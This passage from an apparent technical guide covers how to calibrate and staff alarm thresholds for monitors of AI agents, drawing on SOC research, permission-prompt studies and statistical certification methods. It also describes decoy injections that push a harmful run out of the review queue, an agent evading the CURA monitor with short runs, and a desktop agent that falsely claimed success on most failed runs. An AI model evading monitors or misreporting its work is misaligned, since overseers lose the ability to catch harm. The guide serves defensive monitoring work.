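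A higher threshold almost always saves review time because it produces fewer alarms. It reduces reviewers' distrust of the alarms only if a larger share of the remaining ones are correct. If only one in a hundred of those is real, reviewers will still rarely see a real alarm.

### Evidence from security operations centers

Most of the evidence comes from security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's computers and respond to alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts directly instead of asking people about them, using 115.6 million network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. The alerts covered 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. Over the last 578 days, about 25,000 arrived per day. An automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of them, which left about 13,800 a day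 for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours every day only reviewing alerts, each alert would have received about 19 seconds of one person's time.

Only 1,114 (0.01%) of the 14.4 million alerts in that period belonged to successful attacks. Three attacks succeeded, and one of them, on a database server, accounted for 1,101 of those alerts. The intruder got in at 03:42, the first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst responded at 07:11. The SOC was staffed around the clock, but with fewer people at night. In its incident reports, more attacks started outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours.

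Despite the 0.01% figure, the detection rules were right about most of the alerts. At least 49% were benign triggers, meaning correct detections of something harmless, such as a scan by a security firm that the center had hired. Another 27% were real attacks that failed. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the remaining 24%. An operator who counts failed attacks as harmful would calculate a far higher precision from the same alerts.

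Yang and colleagues studied only one SOC, on an unusually open research network. They also had no record of how analysts judged each alert, so their data show that analysts were short of time but not whether they distrusted the alarms.

Analysts' distrust of alerts is easier to see in interviews. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Interviewees attributed most false positives to benign triggers. One interviewee's customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because the same words are a database command for deleting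 a table.

When a monitor flags a coding agent for deleting a branch at its user's request, the run is harmless, so the alarm counts as false and takes up a reviewer's time. A better detector of deletions would raise the same alarm, because the agent did delete the branch. The operator has to give the monitor the missing context, in this case the user's request. Reviewers should therefore record alarms like this one separately from those in which the monitor misread what happened.

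One incident responder interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues couldn't respect tools that don't explain their alarms. The paper also describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target, whose malware detector raised an alarm. One SOC passed the alarm to another, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also turned off the detector's automatic malware deletion. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the alarm may have met with skepticism, which is plausible but hard to verify afterwards. They interviewed analysts about their opinions of alarms, which can't establish how many attacks analysts missed because they distrusted them. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited participants through senior managers they could reach.

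Larger surveys are less helpful than their sample sizes suggest. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) was sponsored by the software company Elastic. Its sample was 457 security teams in 57 countries, according to Dropzone AI's *Download the 2025 SANS SOC Survey Report*. The most common size for a fully staffed SOC was 2 to 10 people, and 79% of SOCs operated around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, so ten people working 40 hours each can keep only about two on duty at once.

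SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, attributes two much more dramatic findings to the same survey. It says two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace with alerts and nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, but neither figure appears in Crowley's report.

Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon Institute's 2026 survey of 649 North American practitioners, according to CIO Dive. TechSpective reports that the average organization in the survey received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them, and investigated 37%. That is about 229 investigations per person per day, or roughly two minutes each, so either "investigated" includes a quick look or software did much of the investigating. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* describes a survey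 of 250 professionals for the vendor Prophet Security in which the average investigation took 75 minutes and only 28% of alerts went uninvestigated.

Nobody has checked these survey estimates against logs. Respondents can't report attacks they never noticed, and the sponsors sell products that look more necessary if the backlog is large. In the Prophet survey, 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident, but this doesn't show what share of uninvestigated alerts did so. The surveys are more convincing about how teams cope. Two in five Prophet respondents had disabled a detection rule, which is equivalent to setting its threshold to infinity, or had considered doing so, because they couldn't keep up with its alerts.

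### Approving an agent's actions one by one

When Claude Code runs without its automatic check, the user reviews the agent's permission requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests in ordinary use. Most are probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic tested whether people block dangerous requests by giving coding tasks in a test environment to 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

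The result fits with older laboratory research, which found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect) and tend to respond less often to an alarm that has frequently been wrong. In a typical search experiment, people look at an image for a few seconds, perhaps to find a weapon in an X-rayed bag. Permission prompts are fairly similar, since they take seconds and are nearly all harmless. But a security reviewer who spends 15 minutes on an alarm can look things up and reconsider, so the effect could be much smaller.

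Anthropic's experiment has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. They knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different testers. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, or whether it chose the timing of the swap at random. It published the results to explain why it was making its own automatic check the default.

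The experiment is still good evidence that quick approval prompts stop few dangerous actions, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who investigate a short queue of alarms.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed. They would have blocked about 16 if people and software had made independent mistakes. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

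An operator should count the reviewers' misses as well as the monitor's. If a monitor detects 80% of harmful runs and reviewers recognize half of those, together they stop only 40% of harmful runs.

### Setting a threshold from an alarm budget

The alarm budget is the number of alarms per day that reviewers can examine properly. It comes from a simple division:

alarm budget = (reviewer hours per day × share of time spent on alarms × 60) / minutes per alarm

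Suppose the payments agent completes 5,000 runs a day and two reviewers each work eight hours. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), which models staffing at a security operations center, assumes that analysts spend 80% of a shift on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing detection rules. That leaves the two reviewers 768 minutes a day for alarms. At 15 minutes per alarm, they can review 51 alarms a day, or 1.02% of runs. Since estimates of investigation time vary widely, the operator should time their own reviewers.

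Next, the operator sorts the 100,000 runs logged over the last 20 days by score and sets the threshold at the 1,021st highest score. If there are no ties, 1,020 runs score above it, or 51 a day. This method works on unlabelled logs, but an operator with no logs at all has to guess a threshold and correct it after the first few days.

Reviewers could also wait until the evening and read the day's 51 highest-scoring runs. This matches the budget exactly, but it is too slow for the payments agent and suits only agents whose actions can wait until the next day.

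The budget fixes the workload, as long as the number of runs and the distribution of scores stay about the same. It doesn't determine how well the monitor works. The following days all produce 51 alarms from 5,000 runs:

| Harmful runs | Harmful runs flagged | False alarms | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 51 | 1.02% | Undefined |
| 5 | 5 | 46 | 0.92% | 100% |
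| 5 | 0 | 51 | 1.02% | 0% |
| 60 | 51 | 0 | 0% | 85% |

If harm is rare, the false alarm rate can't be much above 1.02%, though its exact value is unknown. The detection rate could be anything, and reviewing the 51 alarms won't reveal it.

An alarm can also fit within the review budget and still not be worth reviewing. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $15, three times the $5 the earlier calculation allowed for a hold. If a hold prevents a $4,000 loss, the break-even precision is 15/4,015, or about 0.37%, before counting the cost of delay. When fewer than about 1 in 270 of the alarms just above the threshold are real, the operator should raise the threshold and leave part of the budget unused. If many more are real, the operator should probably hire another reviewer and lower the threshold.

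### Growth, bursts and decoys

An alarm budget becomes outdated as the agent gets more work. If the payments agent goes from 5,000 to 10,000 runs a day, the old threshold produces 102 alarms a day, and reviewers have seven and a half minutes for each. The operator can raise the threshold to get back to 51, but the monitor will then detect less, and the workload figures don't measure how much less. Operators should track the threshold and the share of runs reviewed, and increase review hours along with the number of runs.

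Alarms also arrive in bursts. At the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied, alerts peaked during a botnet's scan of the network in 2018 and during scans for the newly disclosed Log4j software flaw in early 2022. Some of the Log4j alerts were benign, triggered by outside security firms testing the center's defenses. An AI agent's monitor might produce a similar burst when a popular website changes its layout or the agent gets a new tool.

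Suppose 150 alarms arrive in one day. If both reviewers do nothing else, they can handle 64, which leaves 86. With 51 new alarms on each following day, they can review only 13 old ones a day, so the backlog takes about a week to clear. If the operator had set the threshold for 40 alarms a day, they could review 24 old ones a day and clear the backlog in under four days. A budget that uses all the available time on a normal day is therefore too high. The SOC managers consulted for *Two Can Play That Game* had a standard order for handling emergencies. They first used the remaining 20% of analysts' time, then had managers help, and then brought in on-call staff. The payments operator also needs a rule for held payments that nobody reviews in time.

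An attacker can cause a burst deliberately. If reviewers read only the 51 highest-scoring runs each day, an attacker could send 51 bills with crude injected instructions that the agent will ignore, followed by one with a subtler injection that works. The decoys could push the harmful run to 52nd place. A fixed threshold is safer because the harmful run would still raise an alarm and trigger an automatic hold if its score crossed the threshold, although reviewers would get to it later.

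Grouping alarms by sender makes it harder to fill the queue this way, although an attacker with many accounts can get around it. The groups also have to preserve the details of each alarm. At Yang and colleagues' SOC, the monitoring tool combined alerts about repeated scans from the same address. Partly as a result, nearly half of the alerts didn't identify the machine under attack. The payments operator should keep a link to every run in a group and show the reviewer the highest-scoring ones first.

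Another objection is that choosing the top 51 runs fills the queue even on a day with no harm. A fixed threshold based on unlabelled logs does much the same, since about 1% of ordinary runs will exceed it. Yang and colleagues' SOC had three successful attacks in 578 days. If harmful runs are that rare, reviewers could go months without seeing one, which could lead them to distrust the alerts and miss harmful runs when they occur.

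The operator can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding staged harmful runs to the queue. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) does this in SOCs by injecting synthetic attacks and scoring analysts on whether they identify the attacker, the victim and the steps of the attack. One staged run a day would take up about 2% of the payments operator's review budget. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. This estimate covers only the reviewers, because the staged runs bypass the monitor. It will be too high if staged runs are easier to recognize than real ones.

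### Letting AI triage the alarms

Software can screen alarms and pass only some of them to people. Roelofs (2024) describes a model that combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with two false positives. This result comes from a single company, though, with far more recorded attacks than the operator of a new agent is likely to have.

Language models can investigate alarms without training on the company's past attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. Of these alerts, 225 were attack-related. Each agent could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or sending it to an analyst. Even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

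The agents often treated an empty search result as a reason to dismiss an alert. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking a model to review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and turned 79 correct ones into errors.

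Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge it. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, which works out to about 12 false escalations among the 1,022 benign alerts.

These results may not carry over to more varied attacks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations, slightly better than the new system. However, nobody could have known to choose those rules without seeing the labels. The comparison used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so newer models may do better with the simpler designs.

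Attacks made up 18% of the test alerts, far more than in Yang and colleagues' data. If the new system had the same error rates on 100,000 alerts of which 10 were real, it would send analysts about 1,180 alerts, including nearly all the real ones. The queue would be about 85 times shorter, but 99% of it would still be false alarms.

AI triage can allow the payments operator to set a lower threshold. Suppose the monitor detects 80% of harmful runs when it flags 1% of all runs, and 95% when it flags 5%, or 250 a day. An AI system then reduces the 250 alarms to the 51 that people can review. If it keeps 97% of the flagged harmful runs, 92% of all harmful runs reach a reviewer. If it keeps only 60%, like the best of the five common designs, 57% reach a reviewer, which is worse than the 80% the operator would get by flagging 1% of runs without triage. To break even, the AI system has to keep at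 least 84% (0.80/0.95) of the flagged harmful runs.

Many teams use AI without checking it systematically. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley is particularly worried about analysts who trust AI output they can't verify.

Reviewers can check the triage system by reading a random sample of the alarms it dismisses. If they use 5 of their 51 daily reviews for this, they will check 300 in 60 days. If all 300 are harmless, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the share of dismissed alarms that are harmful. The system dismisses about 200 alarms a day, so it could still be discarding up to two harmful runs daily.

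## How many benign runs it takes to certify a threshold

In the first payments example, the operator set the threshold at the eleventh-highest of 1,000 harmless scores and expected about 1% of harmless runs to raise an alarm. However, there is about a 58% chance that a threshold chosen this way has an actual false alarm rate above 1%. A certified threshold has a false alarm rate below a stated limit, with stated confidence, for units drawn the same way as the calibration set. To be 95% confident of staying below 1%, the operator needs a higher threshold. With a small baseline, they may not be able to certify any threshold.

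### Setting the threshold at the highest score

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set, and the monitor raises an alarm only on scores above it. Let α be the limit on the false alarm rate, and let *c* be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless runs exceed. The false alarm rate exceeds α only if the threshold, and therefore every calibration score, is below *c*. Each calibration score is below *c* with probability 1 − α, so if the *m* calibration runs are independent, the chance that the false alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)^*m*.

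Let δ be the risk of a bad threshold that the operator will accept, which is 5% for 95% confidence. The operator needs (1 − α)^*m* ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives *m* × log(1 − α) ≤ log δ. Dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms (α) | Units for 90% confidence | Units for 95% confidence | Units for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
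| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of benign runs needed is close to 3/α, where α is the limit on the false alarm rate. This is the rule of three again, because when no calibration run exceeds the threshold, the sample contains no false alarms. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many runs, while raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

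The method is much older than AI monitors. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* describes its popularity in the nuclear industry, where analysts use it to set conservative limits from a sample of results. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derive the same minimum for classifiers. (They accidentally swap two of their printed examples: 45 units belong to a 5% limit at 90% confidence, and 29 to a 10% limit at 95%.)

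The payments operator's alarm budget was 1.02% of runs. Certifying a threshold at that limit takes 293 harmless runs. If checking a run takes 15 minutes, the same as reviewing an alarm, checking all 293 takes about 73 hours. Certifying a threshold at a 0.1% limit would take about 749 hours.

### Using a lower-ranked score

A threshold set at the highest benign score depends entirely on one run. If an odd but harmless run scored 97, harmful runs that score 90 will not trigger an alarm. The threshold also produces fewer false alarms, on average, than the operator would accept. With 299 runs and a 1% limit, the average false alarm rate is 1/300, a third of the limit.

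With more runs, the operator can use the *r*th-highest score instead. This threshold lies below *c* only if fewer than *r* of the calibration scores lie above *c*. The number above *c* follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of a bad threshold is

P(fewer than *r* scores above *c*) = Σ C(*m*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*m* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *r* − 1

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs from *m*. The operator takes the largest *r* for which this chance is at most δ. For *r* = 1, the sum is just (1 − α)^*m*, as before.

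An equivalent form of this rule is often easier to compute. Over repeated draws of the calibration set, the false alarm rate of a threshold at the *r*th-highest score follows a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution, with mean *r*/(*m* + 1). The operator chooses the largest *r* for which the 95th percentile of this distribution, called the Beta bound, does not exceed the limit.

The next table gives the number of units at which each rank becomes usable, at 95% confidence.

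| Limit on false alarms | Highest score | 2nd-highest | 3rd-highest | 5th-highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 89 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 181 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 913 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 9,151 |

With 1,000 runs and a 1% limit on the false alarm rate, the payments operator can set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which gives an average false alarm rate of 0.5%. With the original threshold, at the eleventh-highest score, the operator can certify only a limit of about 1.7%.

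Tong and colleagues simulated choosing a threshold without a safety margin. They generated 1,000 datasets and in each chose the lowest threshold that kept false alarms in the data to 5%. Only about half of those thresholds had an actual false alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which estimates the error on several held-out parts of the data in turn, did no better, because it estimates the rate reasonably well but adds no safety margin.

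### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction, a family of calibration methods, offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer runs. If nothing distinguishes a new harmless run from the *m* calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places when they are all ranked by score. It therefore scores above the *r*th-highest calibration score with probability *r*/(*m* + 1). For a 5% limit, 19 runs are enough, because a new run scores above the highest of 19 with probability 1/20.

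The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over future runs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the rate for any one calibration set will differ from this average. Suppose 100 teams each collect 19 harmless runs and set the threshold at the highest score. Their false alarm rates average 5%, but about 38 teams have a rate above 5%, and about 14 have a rate above 10%. If each team had collected 59 runs, the average would be 1.7% and about five teams would exceed 5%.

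A vendor that calibrates a monitor separately for hundreds of customers might reasonably care about the average, but an operator who calibrates once depends on a single threshold and would usually want the high-confidence guarantee.

The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows, but it stays larger relative to the target when the limit is low. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the realized rate is about α(1 − α)/(*m* + 2). With 1,000 units, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points for a 10% target and 0.31 for a 1% target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. That is enough for a 10% target, but for a 1% target the standard deviation is nearly a third of the target itself.

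*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses an average guarantee for a monitor on maintenance agents, which read sensor data from machines and order repairs. The monitor escalates suspicious readings to a person, and the guarantee limits the expected share of a machine's readings that it escalates. At a 5% limit, the method needs at least 19 complete records of healthy operation, each covering one machine. The guarantee covers only the average, so a particular machine can far exceed the limit. In simulations that met the method's assumptions, average escalation stayed between 2.1% and 3.4%, but one repetition reached 5.5%, which the guarantee allows.

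### What the guarantees assume

The high-confidence guarantee requires independent units. Ten retries of one task count as one unit, as do ten sessions in which the agent pays the same bill. The average guarantee needs only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run would make no statistical difference. Gao stresses that exchangeability alone is not enough for the high-confidence guarantee. If all 59 runs come from a week when a website had an unusual layout, they may be exchangeable with the next run that week but are weak evidence about the false alarm rate in other weeks.

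Arunkumar and colleagues show how badly dependence can distort a calibration. Their monitor processes overlapping windows of sensor data, and neighboring windows share 29 of their 30 time steps. It also compares each reading with recent accepted readings, so one rejection can leave its history outdated and cause several more. One version, calibrated on separate windows with a 5% target, escalated 14.0% of clean test windows. Calibrating it on complete machine records, with the monitor running as it would in use, reduced the figure to 3.4%. An operator whose monitor uses information from earlier steps should likewise run it from start to finish on every calibration run.

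Both guarantees also assume that future harmless units come from the same distribution as the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the realized rate may not follow the Beta distribution when units depend on each other or their distribution changes. The calibration set alone cannot show that the deployment will resemble it.

Even when the distribution is the same, the certificate covers only the false alarm rate across the overall mix of tasks. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the monitor that reads only visible text falsely flagged 2 of 75 harmless cases at the 5% limit. Both were Slack tasks, where the false alarm rate was 14.3%. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but a team that uses its agent only for Slack could not rely on the overall 5%.

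Finally, the operator must fix the monitor's model, prompt, and rule for combining step scores into a run score before looking at the calibration scores. Suppose the operator tries ten prompts on the same calibration set and keeps the one that gives the best threshold. Each prompt has up to a 5% chance of a bad threshold, so the chance that at least one is bad could be as high as 50%. To be 95% confident in the chosen prompt's threshold, the operator needs to limit the risk for each prompt to 0.5%. At a 5% limit, this raises the minimum from 59 units to 104. Choosing the prompt on other data keeps the minimum at 59.

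### Tied scores

Tied scores don't invalidate the certificate if the monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the threshold. They make it more conservative, because runs that tie with the threshold don't raise alarms. The certificate fails if ties do raise alarms. Suppose a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and the highest score among 59 harmless runs is 6, shared by nine of them. Raising alarms only above 6 keeps the 5% certificate, but raising them at 6 or above would flag 15% of the calibration runs. Pramod and colleagues raise an alarm when a score reaches the threshold, so under their rule the operator would have to set the threshold at 7.

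*PrefixGuard* (2026), which builds monitors that warn of failing agent runs, had this problem in its original code. The code compared scores in a number format too coarse to register a tiny increase in the threshold, so runs that tied with the threshold raised alarms. This inflated both false alarms and detection for several monitors. With more precise comparisons, 25 of the 48 monitors raised no alarm on any test run at a 10% limit. Those monitors sorted runs into a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the top level that no permissible threshold could raise alarms at that level. More calibration runs would not have helped these monitors, which need scores that distinguish between runs at the top level.

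### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao applied the Beta bound in four settings, with 95% confidence and limits of 5% and 10%. The monitors predicted a different thing in each: whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, and whether a web agent would fail its task. Only the injected-instruction setting involves an attack. The table gives results at the 5% limit for the main activation monitor in each setting.

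| Setting | Benign calibration units | Score used as threshold | False alarm rate in test | Detection rate in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes requests | 69 | Highest | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 12th-highest | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Injections (AgentDojo) | 100 | 2nd-highest | 0% | 5.3% |
| Web tasks (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | None | No alarms possible | No alarms possible |

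On ST-WebAgentBench, the web-agent test described earlier, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.87 but no usable threshold. The test had 23 units, too few to certify a 10% false-alarm limit, which takes 29, or a 5% limit, which takes 59. Gao therefore counts the policy's zero false alarms as an abstention rather than a success.

At 95% confidence, the lowest false alarm limit that 23 units can certify is 12.2%. A conformal rule would have accepted the same data at 5%, because it needs only 19 units. It would have set the threshold at the highest score, with an average false alarm rate of 4.2% but a 31% chance of a true rate above 5%. Gao's abstention therefore results from requiring 95% confidence. An operator whose alarms only trigger a retry that takes little time or compute might accept that risk.

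The test data for this setting contained 2,237 scored actions but far fewer independent samples. The actions came from 173 completed runs, many of which shared a task template, and Gao treats the template as the independent unit. Only 28 templates in the test data supplied harmless runs.

Having enough units to certify a threshold didn't ensure good detection. Gao had set a minimum detection rate of 80% in advance, and no monitor met it at either limit. The reasons varied, but on high-stakes requests the small calibration set was probably a large part of the problem. With 69 units, the 5% limit requires setting the threshold at the highest calibration score, and the monitor caught 50.0% of high-stakes requests. The 10% limit allows the third-highest score, which raised detection to 64.6% with only 2.0% false alarms. With more calibration units, the 5% limit would probably have allowed a similar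 threshold.

For refusals, Gao had 372 units, and more units would have helped less. With a 5% limit on false alarms, an uncertified threshold, set without the safety margin, caught 74.8% of refusals, only about three percentage points more than the certified one. The remaining refusals scored too low to separate from ordinary requests. With a 10% limit, the uncertified threshold caught 81.3%, but its false alarm rate was 11.4%, above the limit.

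On AgentDojo, 100 units were enough to certify both the 5% and 10% limits. However, the 5% threshold caught only 2 of 38 harmful cases, and the 10% threshold was affected by the mismatch between calibration and test cases described earlier.

### CURA's cumulative alarm

CURA, the desktop-agent monitor from Kumar and colleagues, is useful because the agent it monitors rarely reports its own failures. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs.

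At each step, the monitor combines six signals into a step score. The signals include how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working", how many tokens it produces, how unusual its timing and screen changes are compared with successful runs, and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. The monitor standardizes each signal against successful runs, so an ordinary step should score around zero.

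A single bad step is weak evidence, because agents often recover from mistakes. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) that dates from the 1950s. If *S_t* is the score at step *t*, the total *W_t* starts at zero and follows

*W_t* = max(0, *W_(t−1)* + *S_t* − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 at each step makes the total drift down during ordinary work. The total can't fall below zero, so low scores early in a run can't hide trouble later. If five steps score 0.3, 2.5, −1, 3 and 2, the totals are 0, 2, 0.5, 3 and 4.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold, which was 16.97 for the 10% limit, so an alarm usually requires a long stretch of unusual behavior.

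To calibrate the threshold, Kumar and colleagues use successful runs that they did not use to build the signals. A successful run counts as a false alarm if the total crosses the threshold at any step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk of step-by-step monitors in the same way. Kumar and colleagues start with a very high threshold and use an exact binomial test to check whether its false alarm rate is below the limit. They lower the threshold one step at a time until a test fails, then keep the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance, the procedure can certify a threshold whose false alarm rate is too high only if the first such threshold it reaches passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With a fine enough list of thresholds, the result is essentially the same as choosing a rank with the Beta bound.

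| Limit on false alarms | Threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median steps left after the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

These figures are slightly optimistic because Kumar and colleagues measured false alarms on runs they had also used to choose the thresholds. They then split the 290 successful runs at random into separate sets for building the signals, calibration and testing, and repeated this 200 times. At the 10% limit, the average false alarm rate on the test runs was 5.6%, and the monitor caught 41% of failures. The test rate exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% the method allows. All the splits reuse the same runs of one agent on one benchmark, so the results support the calibration procedure but provide little evidence about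 new kinds of tasks.

CURA is designed to detect failing tasks, not malice. At the 10% limit, it caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught two of nine browser failures and none of the five in document editing and media playback. The failures it missed usually ended quickly, with little sign of trouble. A successful prompt injection could easily look the same, and one against a payments agent would often be over before a running total could build up.

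Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception in their data and did not test an agent trying to evade the monitor. They note that such an agent could keep its runs short and avoid the telltale phrases. The detection rate could then fall sharply without affecting the false alarm certificate.

### Extrapolating beyond the highest score

Suppose the payments operator wants a false alarm rate of 0.1% but has only the 1,000 harmless runs. The high-confidence method needs 2,995 runs, and even the average guarantee needs 999. But the 1,000 scores contain some information about how quickly high scores become rarer, which the operator can use by applying extreme value theory, the method hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

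For the payments agent, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a fairly high score *u* with plenty of runs above it. Say that 100 of the 1,000 runs score above 50.
2. Subtract 50 from each of those 100 scores to get the amounts by which they exceed *u*.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these amounts. It gives the chance that a run above *u* also exceeds a higher score *y* as (1 + ξ(*y* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ). The scale σ describes how spread out the amounts are. The shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins: a positive ξ means that extreme scores remain fairly common, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have a maximum.
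4. Find the score at which the fitted curve reaches the target. If a share *p* of runs exceeds *u*, the threshold for a false alarm rate α is *u* + (σ/ξ)((*p*/α)^ξ − 1). Here *p* is 10% and α is 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The following three curves all put the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate at 71.4, as in the original example, but give different thresholds for a 0.1% rate.

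| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Threshold for 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 11.6 | 84.9 |
| 0 | 9.3 | 92.8 |
| 0.2 | 7.3 | 105.3 |

With 100 runs above *u*, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so if the best estimate is zero, the data are compatible with all three rows. The threshold in the last row is above the monitor's maximum score of 100, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. A bounded score can't have a positive ξ all the way up to its maximum, but a positive ξ may still fit a sample of 100 runs.

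The operator could use more runs by lowering *u*, but then ordinary runs would influence the estimate of the tail. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes this choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 are also a problem, because the distribution is continuous and these scores can take only a few values above *u*.

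Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, warn that the fitted curve can put the threshold too low and cause too many false alarms, so they suggest using the upper end of a confidence interval instead. For a 0.1% target, the operator could estimate the score that 0.05% of harmless runs exceed and take the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for it. If the interval is accurate, the average false alarm rate is at most 0.1%. In simulations and river flow forecasts, their method gave useful limits where ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite ones. But with only 100 runs to estimate the tail, the payments operator's upper limit may well be above the highest score the monitor can give.

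One argument for extrapolation is that its main assumption is mild. Far enough out, the tails of most well-known distributions approach the generalized Pareto form, a result Engelke and colleagues compare to the central limit theorem. The operator also has to set some threshold, and one that uses all 100 high scores is easier to defend than a guess and may be more useful than one that never triggers an alarm.

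The main objection, which Engelke and colleagues state themselves, is that any guarantee about a range with no data has to come from an assumption. The assumption is more plausible for rivers than for agents, because an agent's highest harmless scores may come from a different kind of task from the rest. Suppose 1 in 500 of the payments agent's runs is a legitimate refund to a new foreign account, and the monitor always scores these at 98. The 1,000 calibration runs have a 13.5% chance of including none of these refunds. A curve fitted to the other runs could then put the threshold at 92.8, and the refunds alone would cause a false alarm rate of 0.2%, twice the target. With 2,995 runs, the chance of missing every refund would be only 0.25%, and the certificate from the highest score would already include that risk, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the tail.

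Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a new domain. The methods that Engelke and colleagues review treat extreme cases as rare draws from the same distribution as the data. If the 1,000 runs came from another company's payments agent, the operator would be extrapolating the tail of that agent's scores without having seen the tail of their own agent's scores. Gao avoids extrapolation and lets the policy abstain. An extrapolated threshold seems reasonable for a low-stakes response such as a retry while the operator collects more runs, but it shouldn't count as certified.

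## Building a benign baseline before launch

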